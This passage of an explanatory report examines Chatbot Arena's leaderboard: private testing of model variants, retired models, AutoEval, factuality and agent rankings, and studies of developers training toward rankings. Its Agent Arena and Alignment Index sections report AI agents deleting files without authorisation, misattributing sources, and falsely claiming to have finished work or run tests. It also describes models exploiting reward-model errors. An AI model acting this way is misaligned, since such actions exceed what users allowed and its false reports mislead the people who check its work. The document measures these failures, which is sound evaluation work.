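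LMArena answered that Arena-Hard is not Arena. No visitors voted in the experiment, so it does not show that training on Arena data would raise a model's Arena score by 112% or any other amount. The objection is fair, and the 204 points cannot be read as a forecast. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its ranking of models had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models that nobody had trained on this mixture, and it could weaken once someone optimizes for the test, because a model might learn to give answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than visitors do.

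LMArena is less convincing if it means the result has no bearing on Arena. Its own team built Arena-Hard from visitors' prompts as a substitute for their votes. Training on the kinds of requests that appear in a test usually improves scores on that test, whoever judges the answers. Only a trial with human voters could show how much of the gain carries over to Arena.

The MMLU results are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Scores fell by 2.1 points with 30% Arena data but only 0.6 points with 70%, so more Arena data did not steadily damage the model's knowledge. The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to Arena-like prompts. But MMLU does not measure how helpfully a model answers open questions, as a comparison of Vicuna and LLaMA-13B had shown in 2023, so some of the higher win rate may reflect better answers.

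The experiment shows what a developer could do with the data. The researchers think it "likely" that companies already use it this way because a high rank is valuable, but they have no training records from any company. They also note that a developer can benefit without training on the prompts directly. For example, it could use them to decide how much mathematics or Russian to include in its own data, or write artificial training examples that resemble them.

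### Models that disappeared

Arena also stops showing older models. Its software listed 47 of the 243 public models in the audit as retired, but the researchers found that 205 had nearly or completely stopped appearing in battles without notice to their developers. By their measure, Arena had dropped 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones. Open models were dropped more often, but the gap is modest compared with the difference in data.

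A retired model keeps its old score, which can mislead when visitors' requests change. The researchers illustrated this with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. They simulated 1,000 battles in which most requests were of the first kind, then another 1,000 in which the second kind came to dominate. If D stays, its score can recover in the later battles. If the site retires D halfway, its score still mostly reflects the tasks it was bad at, and because all the scores are calculated together, the error affects the other models too. The final rankings differed between the two cases.

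A second simulation, with seven models, restricted which models could be paired against each other. Bradley–Terry can compare two models that have never been paired, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. When the connections were too sparse, the simulated ranking no longer matched the models' true strengths.

Both simulations use invented numbers chosen to bring out the problem. They show that retiring models carelessly can distort a ranking, but not whether Arena's ranking was wrong, or by how much. LMArena did not dispute this and promised to mark retired models clearly.

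### Willison's objection and the new rules

In its first reply, on X, LMArena said that its policy prevented companies from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing" because it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison (2025) found this answer disappointing in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. A company that tests dozens of variants can release whichever scored highest, so the published score can belong to a model chosen using test results that nobody else saw.

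Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model stating how many variants the company had tested and what they had scored. He would have more confidence in a model if all 21 variants had done well than if 20 had done poorly, because 20 poor scores could make him suspect that the company had tuned the last variant to the voters' taste. He also passed on a suggestion from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, to watch which models software developers pay for through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Willison cautioned that one very large customer could shift OpenRouter's ranking by switching models.

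The researchers made five recommendations, which Cohere repeated on its own website. Arena has since revised its policy several times, and its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* contains the rules that applied in late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no withdrawals | Not adopted: Arena shares results privately, and a developer may withdraw an unreleased model |
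| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted: Arena reserves the right to retire models and gives examples of reasons |
| Choose pairings to reduce uncertainty about the ranking | Partly adopted: public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments |
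| Publish a full list of retired models | Adopted |

The change in how often models appear came late. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) issued on 8 September, a model's chance of appearing still rose with its score and the score's uncertainty. By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had replaced this with roughly equal chances. This reduces the advantage of having a leading model, but a company with many models still receives more prompts than a company with one. Unreleased models can also take up much of the traffic because the rules reserve only a fifth of battles for pairs of public models.

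Arena did act on the problem of luck. In its reply, LMArena had planned to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, until the released model collected 2,000 fresh votes. The September 2025 policy is broader, labeling the score of any privately tested model "preliminary", however many variants the company tried. But it requires "enough" fresh votes without giving a number. It also does not specify whether Arena discards the earlier votes or adds the new ones to them, which determines how quickly the error disappears.

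Arena's April 2026 rules address what went wrong with Llama 4. A company may now have a model's score on the leaderboard shortly before general release if it publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be the same one. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Companies must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days.

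These rules make it harder for a company to advertise one model and release another. A company can still test 27 variants and release the one voters prefer, and the rules do not provide the footnote that Willison wanted. This is consistent with LMArena's view that such selection is a service to developers and the public, but it means that outsiders cannot tell how much of a model's score came from selection.

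Singh, Nan and colleagues did not withdraw their main findings. The version they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 keeps the figures, though its abstract no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI and refers to "one provider" with 27 variants. Their conference slides still list private testing and the "handpicking" of scores as the first finding. Other researchers have shown that people can manipulate the votes, a separate weakness that the audit did not investigate.

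### Correcting for luck

Luck affects other leaderboards too, even without private testing. When many models take the same test, the one in first place has probably been somewhat lucky, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *SOTA or Luck?* on 14 benchmarks with fixed tasks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and checked how far the winner's score there exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the average excess to the size of the full test to estimate how much the leader's published score overstated its ability.

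The estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it was 0.9 points, and two models shared the lead with 79.2%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The test could not determine the order of the 13 leading models, out of 173.

Xu and colleagues did not analyse Arena's votes, so their percentages do not apply to it. The comparison still supports LMArena's argument about luck. A model that leads a 500-task benchmark by luck keeps that advantage until someone writes new tasks, while Arena collects new votes every day. A laboratory that switched its focus from Arena to fixed tests could still benefit from chance by entering many similar models.

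Arena now shows part of this uncertainty by listing, next to each model's rank, the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow. Readers can see, for example, that a model in fourth place might belong anywhere from second to tenth, although a company can still advertise only the single rank.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* analyzes the effect of a company publicly entering several copies of the same model when it cares only about the best result. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%. The researchers prove that under Bradley–Terry an extra copy helps any model with a realistic but uncertain chance of winning, provided there are enough models and votes. The proof assumes that voters behave exactly as the formula requires, so the problem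 does not depend on voters being careless or divided.

They also simulated the effect, using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. A single extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair, such as programming and expert questions, and for models whose scores were close to several others.

The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models. The site then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models the company ranked above it. If a company enters two identical copies, X and Y, and ranks X first, Y cannot receive a higher score than X.

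| Scores from the votes | Corrected scores | Company's best result |
|---|---|---|
| X 1510, Y 1500 | X 1510, Y 1500 | 1510 |
| X 1500, Y 1510 | X 1500, Y 1500 | 1500 |

The company's best result always equals X's score, so it gains nothing if Y scores well by luck. The site's operators do not need to know that X and Y are copies. If companies rank their models correctly, the method also cannot increase the largest error in the scores. In the simulations, it removed most of the advantage of entering copies.

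But a company might not rank its models honestly. If it hopes to win the leaderboard for open-weight models, it may rank its open model above a slightly better proprietary one, so that a low score the proprietary model gets by chance can't lower the open model's score. To prevent this, the researchers suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard. A company may also not know which of its models is best, so they propose ignoring its ranking wherever the votes already separate two models clearly.

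They recommend private testing as another way for a company to find out, as long as the public score uses only fresh votes. The company then can't keep a lucky score, but it can still learn from the private votes which of its 27 variants people like most, put that variant at the top of its list and keep the full 39 points.

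## Arena as a company, 2025–2026

In April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 launch and *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena's founders turned their university project into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc. Until then the project had run on grants and donations from Google's data-science platform Kaggle, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the cloud company Together AI, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*, a Turkish summary of a Bloomberg report. In May, Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office led its first funding round. The company had nothing to sell yet but planned to offer analytics and business services while keeping voting free, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform* (2025).

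Its first product, AI Evaluations, came out in September 2025, and revenue grew quickly.

| | Money raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | – |
| December 2025 | – | – | $30 million |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | – |

Bloomberg attributed the May valuation to unnamed sources, according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). Bort (2026) reported the January round for TechCrunch in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* summarises TechCrunch's account of the October round.

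Annualized revenue is a recent month's income multiplied by twelve. The $30 million therefore represented $2.5 million a month, according to the notes to Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an interview with Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that customers pay for what they use and that Angelopoulos has acknowledged this income is not recurring. Customers could therefore cut their spending as quickly as they raised it.

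Arena's customers are AI laboratories and businesses that use AI. Felicis, a venture capital firm that co-led the January round, says the world's leading model developers use the product. Customers receive detailed analyses of a model's performance based on visitors' feedback, and Arena also shares some of that feedback with developers. Sacra, a market-research firm, says a laboratory can test a checkpoint, a saved version of a model in training, on real prompts before release. A business can use the same service to find which model suits its tasks. The price depends on the number of battles, votes and prompts.

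This revenue is better evidence of interest in voters' preferences than a claim made at a product launch is, because customers pay for the information. But the published totals do not separate revenue from laboratories and other businesses, or revenue from checkpoint tests and comparisons of finished models.

### A model that predicts the votes

Human votes take days to collect. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's Arena score in under an hour. It relies on a reward model that Arena trained on millions of its visitors' votes. Like the reward models that laboratories use in preference training, it gives each answer to a prompt a single number. To score a new model, Arena follows four steps:

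1. Take prompts from recent battles, together with the answers that other models gave.
2. Replace one of the two answers in each battle with the new model's answer to the same prompt.
3. Have the reward model score both answers, and turn the difference into a fractional vote.
4. Add these votes to the human votes on the other models, and calculate the new model's Arena score in the usual way.

The conversion in the third step uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives the new answer 1.2 and the old one 0.8, the new model receives

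1 / (1 + e^−(1.2 − 0.8)) = 0.60

of a vote and its opponent the other 0.40.

Arena uses its own text reward model as the judge, rather than a general-purpose language model like the one its founders used for MT-Bench. It reports that the reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. Arena (2026) also found that general-purpose judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers.

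To test AutoEval, Arena trained the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026, then predicted the scores of models released after that date. The predicted ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the later human ranking. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval identified the better model over 90% of the time when the real score gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. Arena points out that human votes also can't reliably separate models less than 5 points apart.

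This correlation is impressive, but it comes from models by many developers, with scores that can differ widely. Checkpoints from one training run may score within a few points of each other, where AutoEval is least reliable. As with Arena-Hard's correlation, nobody had trained the models to score well with the automatic judge.

### Choosing between checkpoints

A laboratory with such a scorer could use it during development as follows:

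1. It trains forty checkpoints that differ in their data or in how much weight they give to various rewards.
2. Each checkpoint answers the same few thousand prompts of the kind that Arena's visitors write.
3. The scorer compares the answers with those of known models and predicts an Arena score for each checkpoint.
4. The laboratory keeps the three with the highest predictions and has people vote on them.
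5. It starts the next round of training from the winner.

Testing all forty with 3,000 human votes each would take 120,000 votes, while testing three takes 9,000. A laboratory that had to wait days for each result could now try several changes in an afternoon. This makes it easier to tune a model to voters' taste and removes one of the practical obstacles that had led researchers to use proxy benchmarks.

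Arena recommends something close to this, saying that AutoEval can shortlist "the most promising models from a large pool" before a full evaluation with human voters. It does not say whether developers can run the scorer themselves, how many checkpoints they may submit, or whether they can see scores for individual answers. It has promised the public an estimate labelled "AutoEval" on the day a model launches, and it updates that estimate when enough people have voted.

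A developer that receives one score per checkpoint can choose between finished versions of a model. If it receives a score for every answer, it can also train the model on those scores, because reinforcement learning uses them to make higher-scoring answers more likely. A developer without per-answer scores could build its own scorer from public votes and any feedback it receives from Arena, although it would have less data.

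### When a higher score means a worse answer

Searching for answers that a reward model scores highly turns up mostly good ones at first, because the reward model is right more often than not. Later it turns up more and more answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The predicted score keeps rising, but people like the answers less. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's judgments, then optimized answers against a small model and used the large one to check whether the answers had improved. As optimization continued, the large model's score rose, levelled off and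 fell, while the small model's score kept rising. The decline came later when the small model had been trained on more comparisons.

The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score. For this method the researchers found that the real gain followed the curve

real gain = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The distance d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's typical ones. A larger α means that the scorer is a better guide at the start, and a larger β means that its errors take over sooner. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

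| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The winner's predicted score rises from row to row because the top score in a larger pool is, on average, higher. But choosing from 60,000 answers brings barely more real improvement than choosing from four. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a slightly different curve, which also rises and then falls.

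DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In a follow-up, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with DPO and similar methods also got worse when training went on too long, often before they had seen all the training data once.

These experiments used AI models as judges, so they don't show when Arena's voters would start to object. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes a test that LMArena ran with real voters in 2024. LMArena trained models with DPO, using a different reward model for each, and had visitors compare the results in 12,190 battles to learn which tests of a reward model predict how good a chatbot it will produce. Arena has published the corresponding figures for AutoEval's accuracy as a judge, but those don't establish how well AutoEval would work as a training target.

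Choosing once among forty checkpoints is unlikely to cause much over-optimization, because each score is an average over thousands of prompts and a checkpoint must do well on many of them to win. Training against the reward model is much riskier, since it can shape every answer to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. Arena's human votes would eventually expose a model that had exploited AutoEval, but until they arrived the developer could advertise an inflated score at launch, when publicity is most valuable. Arena also has to keep retraining the scorer, since visitors' standards change and the differences between leading models become subtler.

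Arena, which sells measurements of human preference, has itself shown that training on its votes can raise a model's rank. On 2 October 2026, it published a training method for image generators that combines a reward for human preference, learned from five million of its votes, with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. The method took FLUX.2-dev, an image model that anyone can download, to second place on Arena's live leaderboard, where visitors vote, and lifted Ideogram 4 above every open-source model on the list. Over-optimization evidently did not cancel the gains, although the explicit criteria may have helped to prevent over-optimization.

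### Checking the facts

Arena also began to measure qualities that voters miss. On 14 July 2026 it added an optional text ranking that accounts for factual accuracy and a similar one for models that search the web. Arena explains how it calculates both rankings.

It starts with a random sample of battles and extracts each checkable claim from the two answers. The current age of a president qualifies, but an opinion about the president's performance does not. AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels. It averages them for each answer and turns the difference into a result:

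factual result for A = 1 / (1 + e^−((A's average − B's average) / T))

The constant T controls how much a small difference counts. Arena sets it so that factual results vary as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1 and the averages were 0.95 and 0.80, A would receive 0.82 of a win.

An answer without checkable claims ties with an answer whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. If neither answer contains such claims, the battle has no factual result. A model could therefore get an excellent factual record by refusing to commit itself, but the human votes would count against it. Arena combines the two when it estimates the models' strengths, by minimising

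(1 − w) × error on human votes + w × error on factual results

with a small extra penalty that keeps the estimates stable. The weight w is 25%. Arena says that at this weight, models that are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". That depends on how widely factual scores differ. If the combined score behaves roughly like a weighted average, a model with a 40-point lead in preference must trail by 120 points in factuality before it loses its place.

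Arena had checked more than two million claims by the launch. In its text battles, answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of all claims were true. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have no errors about 50% of the time (0.87⁵). Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the share of answers without errors may be higher. The checkers can also be wrong, and Arena's help page, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, warns that they are very pedantic.

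Preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation across models. Most of the models voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 dropped sharply. Preference scores had climbed at nearly every company, but Arena found that only OpenAI's factual scores had improved steadily over the same period. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025.

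This supports the critics' view that a company's models can please voters more without becoming more accurate, but the audit does not identify the cause. Longer answers contain more claims, and so more chances for a mistake, even if they are more useful. Accuracy may also have stayed level because developers concentrated on other abilities, such as programming, rather than because they trained for votes.

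### Measuring what agents do

In Agent Mode, visitors give a model a task such as building a website or analysing a file. The model works through it in several steps, using tools such as a web browser and a command line. Arena built its first rankings on much shorter exchanges. In one week, visitors set 160,480 tasks, and Arena counted code writing as the largest category, at 17.5%. About three quarters of the sessions used at least one tool.

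Arena introduced Agent Arena, its ranking for this work, on 4 June 2026. Arena examines the full record of each session for signs of success and failure, rather than relying on a choice between two answers. Sacra lists four of these signs: the user confirms that the job is done, the user has to correct the model, the model invents a tool or its output, and the model recovers after a command fails. Arena combines such signals into a percentage called net improvement. On 13 August, with 1.79 million sessions and 49 models in the table, Arena (2026) put Claude Opus 5 first at 12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol second at 10.86%. It listed their costs per task as $1.78 and $1.38, respectively.

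Arena later revised the method and split the results into several boards. Its *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November used a point scale and covered more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points.

This kind of score still depends heavily on users' reactions. They contain more information than a vote, since someone who asked for a working program soon notices when it fails. But a person who sees a finished website may never learn that the model didn't run the tests listed as complete in its output.

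Arena published the Alignment Index on 8 October 2026. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions, which Arena evaluates for misconduct such as acting without authorisation (for example, deleting files), attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have completed work.

The sample averages about 3,300 sessions per model. If a model misbehaves in 2% of them, the 95% margin of error is about half a percentage point either way, so neighbouring models could easily change places in another sample. Models would be easier to tell apart if failures were more common.

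The alignment index ranked models differently from the agent ranking of the same weeks. Claude Opus 5.5, at its strongest setting, entered the agent ranking for 5–11 October in first place, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). UA.News reports that it was sixth on the preliminary alignment list, which several OpenAI models led. A model can satisfy users better than its rivals do and still behave worse if users don't notice an unauthorised action or a false report.

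The difference is suggestive but should not be exaggerated. Sixth out of 27 is a good result, and Arena counts Opus 5.5 among the highest-scoring models. The two rankings also use different samples, and a model's setting can affect its behaviour. Arena reports that alignment has improved with each generation of models, but this could mean only that more capable models make fewer mistakes. Comparing the alignment scores with general capability, as Ren and colleagues recommended for safety benchmarks in 2024, would help to distinguish better conduct from greater skill.

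### What Arena is paid to measure

Arena's business model gives critics a new argument, because the laboratories that compete on the leaderboard also pay the company that runs it, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. Arena benefits if developers care about small differences in human preference and test for them often, since a laboratory that compares forty checkpoints is a better customer than one that tests a single finished model. The October valuation was 31 times Arena's annualized revenue in June, so investors evidently expected sales to grow a great deal. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena also tells its voters that they are "guiding AI towards your values".

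The concern is that Arena profits from more tuning, whichever company wins. None of the published evidence shows that a company has bought a better score, and LMArena promised to remain neutral when it raised its first $100 million.

Arena argues in its October funding announcement, quoted in ITHome's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, that fixed tests fail once models recognise them, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use. A group of graduate students would have struggled to pay for checking two million claims and analysing 90,000 sessions. Some of the results are also inconvenient for large developers. The factuality ranking lowered Anthropic's and Google's models, and the alignment index put the newest leader of the agent ranking in sixth place.

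Arena's income depends on demand for evaluation, and preference tuning is only one source of that demand. A laboratory that trained its model mainly with verifiable rewards would still want to know whether people liked the result. Businesses that compare models for their own use may have no interest in training, and they would probably pay for measures of accuracy and reliability.

How strongly Arena's income encourages preference tuning therefore depends on what customers buy. If most of the money comes from repeated preference tests of checkpoints, preference tuning pays for the corrective measures, which are a sideline. If customers pay as readily for tests of factuality and conduct, Arena could prosper while making votes less important. Arena also launched the factuality ranking as an option that readers must switch on, so a developer could still top the default table, and announce it,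 without being rewarded for more accurate answers.

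## Do developers train toward the ranking? Models and data from 2026

Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for Arena's voters, and laboratories now pay Arena to learn what voters like, but these facts don't show how strongly the ranking influences developers in general. Researchers studied this in 2026 by calculating what a developer would do if it cared only about its rank, and by searching Arena's records for signs of such behaviour.

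### A race without a finish

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a leaderboard as a game between developers. Each developer has a model of fixed quality, which its rivals know but the organiser of the test does not. All the developers decide at the same time how much to spend on extra training that raises the score on this test without making the model better in general. The reward depends only on rank:

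payoff = reward for the rank reached − cost of the extra training

The researchers ask whether this game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change as long as the others keep theirs. Often it has none. For example, suppose two models have qualities of 60 and 58. Each developer loses 1 for every extra point of score, and gains 10 for first place and nothing for second. Scores move in whole points, and the higher-quality model wins ties.

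| What happens | Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Weaker developer's payoff | Stronger developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends anything | 58 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| The weaker developer overtakes | 61 | 60 | 7 | 0 |
| The stronger developer draws level and wins the tie | 61 | 61 | −3 | 9 |
| They continue point by point | 67 | 67 | −9 | 3 |
| The weaker developer gives up | 58 | 67 | 0 | 3 |
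| The stronger developer cuts back | 58 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

When both developers have 67 points, the weaker one needs 68 to win. Reaching 68 would cost it as much as the prize is worth, so it stops spending. The stronger developer is then paying for seven points it doesn't need. When it cuts that spending, it becomes cheap to overtake again, and the cycle restarts.

No other pair of scores is stable either. If the stronger developer wins, the loser would do better to spend nothing, and the winner then has no reason to spend anything. But if neither spends, the weaker developer can win a prize of 10 by spending 3. If the weaker developer wins, the stronger developer can match its score for 2 less than the winner paid and still make a profit.

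Chen and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of developers. If even one can overtake the next for less than the difference in reward, the game has no equilibrium. If none can, the only equilibrium is for everyone to spend nothing, and the ranking then follows true quality. In the example, a prize of 3 or less would stop the race. The researchers therefore worry more about developers tuning their models without end than about a leaderboard settling on the wrong order.

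Both conditions for such a race seem to hold near the top of Arena. Companies advertise first place, so reaching it is valuable, and the leading scores are so close that a small improvement may be enough to take it.

However, the proof covers only definite choices, and developers who choose at random can reach a balance. If developers in the example can buy fractions of a point, they are in balance when each spends nothing 20% of the time and otherwise aims for a random score between 60 and 68. Aiming for 64, for example, costs the weaker developer 6 and gives it a 60% chance of winning the prize of 10, so it breaks even on average, as it does at every other target in that range. The better model then comes first only 52% of the time, and the two developers spend an average of 8 between them. Laboratories hide their plans from one another, so this balance may describe them better than the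 cycle does. A leaderboard can therefore settle into a pattern in which rank is a very poor guide to quality.

The game supports the third step of the entrenchment claim, that developers respond to a ranking by training toward it. It can't support the fourth, that they neglect other methods, because each model's quality is fixed from the start and a developer has nothing else to invest in. In the game, all the extra training is also worthless to users, whereas on Arena some of what wins votes does make a model more useful.

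### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues analyse a remedy called tune-before-test. The organiser gives every submitted model the same amount of training on the kind of task in the test before comparing them. A developer that has already trained for the test gains little advantage, because its rivals catch up on the easy improvements and further improvements are harder for everyone.

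For this to work, three things must be true of the training, and its cost per unit must not fall as a developer does more of it:

- With equal training, the better model scores higher.
- Each additional round of training helps less than the one before, and every model's score approaches a ceiling.
- The extra training a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

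The researchers checked these conditions on Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, using model size as a stand-in for quality. They trained each model on Winogrande, a test in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to, and fitted a curve to its progress. They used the curves to calculate how much extra training it would take to change the ranking of at least one model. Without tune-before-test, 18 steps of eight examples each were enough. If every model had first received 3,000 steps, the developer of a lower-ranked model would need at least 384,668 more.

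Nobody ran those 384,668 steps, which would require about three million examples. The figure comes from extending the fitted curves to a region where they are almost flat, so a small error in the estimated ceiling would change it enormously. The evidence that overtaking becomes much harder is stronger than the evidence for the exact number. The conditions also held for most of the other eight tests. One exception was HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where no amount of training let a smaller model catch a larger one, so nobody would have a reason to race. Real competitors are probably closer in quality than models of very different sizes.

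The organiser may not need anything like 3,000 steps. Chen and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for two neighbouring models:

steps needed ≈ (value of the higher rank, in steps ÷ steps needed to catch up without tuning)^γ

The exponent γ compares how much the weaker and the stronger model gain from the same training. For the pair that was hardest to stabilise, catching up took about 13.7 steps and γ was about 0.33. If the higher rank were worth 1,000 steps of training to the weaker developer, the organiser would need (1,000 / 13.7)^0.33, or about 4 steps. This estimate leaves out a constant factor, so it indicates only the rough scale.

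All nine tests have answers that a program can check. The equivalent on Arena would be to train every model on the same sample of votes, perhaps with DPO, and have visitors compare the results. LMArena did something similar in its 2024 test of reward models, so it could probably do this for open-weight models. For proprietary models, the developers would have to hand over the network or do the training themselves, and Arena would have to trust them.

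The necessary conditions are also less likely to hold for votes. A multiple-choice test has a maximum score, but an Arena score is relative, and voters' standards change. More training can also make answers worse through reward over-optimization. If Arena gave every model the same extra preference training, that training might improve a lightly tuned model and damage a heavily tuned one. The ranking could then depend on how much each model could still gain from such training.

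Even if it worked, tune-before-test would give the critics only part of what they want. Giving every model extra preference training would reduce the reward for developers who do it themselves, but it would favour models that respond well to that training. Visitors would also be voting on models that nobody can use, while Arena's current rules try to ensure that the ranked model is the released one. Style control has gaps, but it is a more practical way to reduce the reward for tuning because it does not change the models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tune-before-test method takes computing time from the organiser and may make it harder to distinguish what a model can do from how well it adapts.

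### What a win rate rewards

In that game a developer decides only how much to spend. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies where a developer would direct its efforts. A new developer divides a fixed amount of quality among several tasks, and on each task users choose between its model and the existing ones. They choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so they usually, but not always, pick the better answer.

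In one of their examples, the existing model is worth 5 to users on each of two tasks, and the new developer has 12 to divide. It can build an all-rounder worth 6 on both tasks or a specialist worth 12 on one and nothing on the other. The formula gives these averages over the two tasks:

| | All-rounder (6 and 6) | Specialist (12 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 73% | 50% |
| Win rate × value of the answer | 4.4 | 6.0 |
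| Value to users of the answers they choose | 5.7 | 8.5 |

The all-rounder wins more often, but the specialist is much better for users, who can take its answers on one task and the old model's on the other. The win rate favours the all-rounder because a model that already wins almost every battle on a task gains almost nothing there by improving further. Donahue and Raghavan propose weighted winrate, the measure in the second row, which gives a developer more credit for winning with an excellent answer than with one that is slightly better than its rival's.

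The result depends on how strong the newcomer is. With a total quality of only 8 to divide among tasks, an all-rounder wins 27% of the time and a specialist 48%, so specialising raises even the ordinary win rate. The researchers prove that a developer with enough quality to divide maximises its win rate by dividing it equally among all tasks. In that case, the weighted measure leads to a strictly better result for users.

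On Arena, this would mean asking visitors to rate an answer as well as choose it, for example from one to five stars. The site could then distinguish a holiday planner's mild preference from a nurse's need for the correct dose. But ratings wouldn't make voters better judges, and someone who prefers a flattering answer would probably give it five stars.

The argument also assumes that improving a model on one task means giving up quality on another. Training on mathematics may also make a model better at programming, in which case an all-round model would cost less to build than the example implies.

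### When competitors become alike

Developers also differ in what they do well. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, include these differences and then compare their theory with Arena's records. Each developer invests in several capabilities, such as programming and writing, and receives

payoff = average win rate against its rivals, weighted by category − cost of the investment

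The organiser sets the weight of each category. A production function describes how a developer's investment turns into capability. It represents everything that makes one laboratory better at something than another, such as its data or staff.

If two developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. If their functions are only similar, their models will be similar, provided the equilibrium is stable enough that small differences don't grow. A shared ranking can therefore lead developers to build similar models, an outcome the researchers call monoculture.

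Comparative advantage works against this. In one example, two categories count equally, and two developers with opposite strengths are each four times as productive in one category as in the other. Each invests only in its stronger category, winning two thirds of the battles there and losing two thirds in the other. Investing a little more in the stronger category would return exactly what it costs. The same money would return only half as much in the weaker category, so neither developer gains by changing. If each were more than half as productive in its weaker category as in its stronger one, both would invest in both categories.

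But developers with different strengths can still end up with the same profile. In another example, one category has 65% of the weight. The two developers spend their money on entirely different kinds of work, because each has a different best way to improve in that category. Their models still have almost exactly the same proportions of the two capabilities. Similar models are therefore not proof of similar training methods, which matters for the entrenchment claim.

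### Two and a half years of Arena ratings

Raman and colleagues collected records on 422 models from 59 organisations, covering March 2024 to September 2026. They analysed the eight of Arena's 28 categories that were available throughout: programming, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, long requests, longer conversations and English.

To see whether developers improve more where they are further behind, the researchers examined changes in each developer's top-rated model. Twelve developers had enough changes to analyze, 106 in total. In each category, the researchers measured how far the old model had trailed the best rival and how much the new model improved on the old one. A gap 10 points wider predicted 4.8 points more improvement, and the relationship was positive for ten of the twelve developers.

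Chance could produce some of this pattern. If an old model's score was too low by bad luck, both its gap and the later improvement will look too large. The researchers corrected for this using Arena's published margins of error, and the result barely changed. They also split 116,257 battles randomly in half and scored every model separately on each half. They found that luck alone would produce about 1 point of false improvement for every 10 points of gap, so it probably explains about a fifth of the effect.

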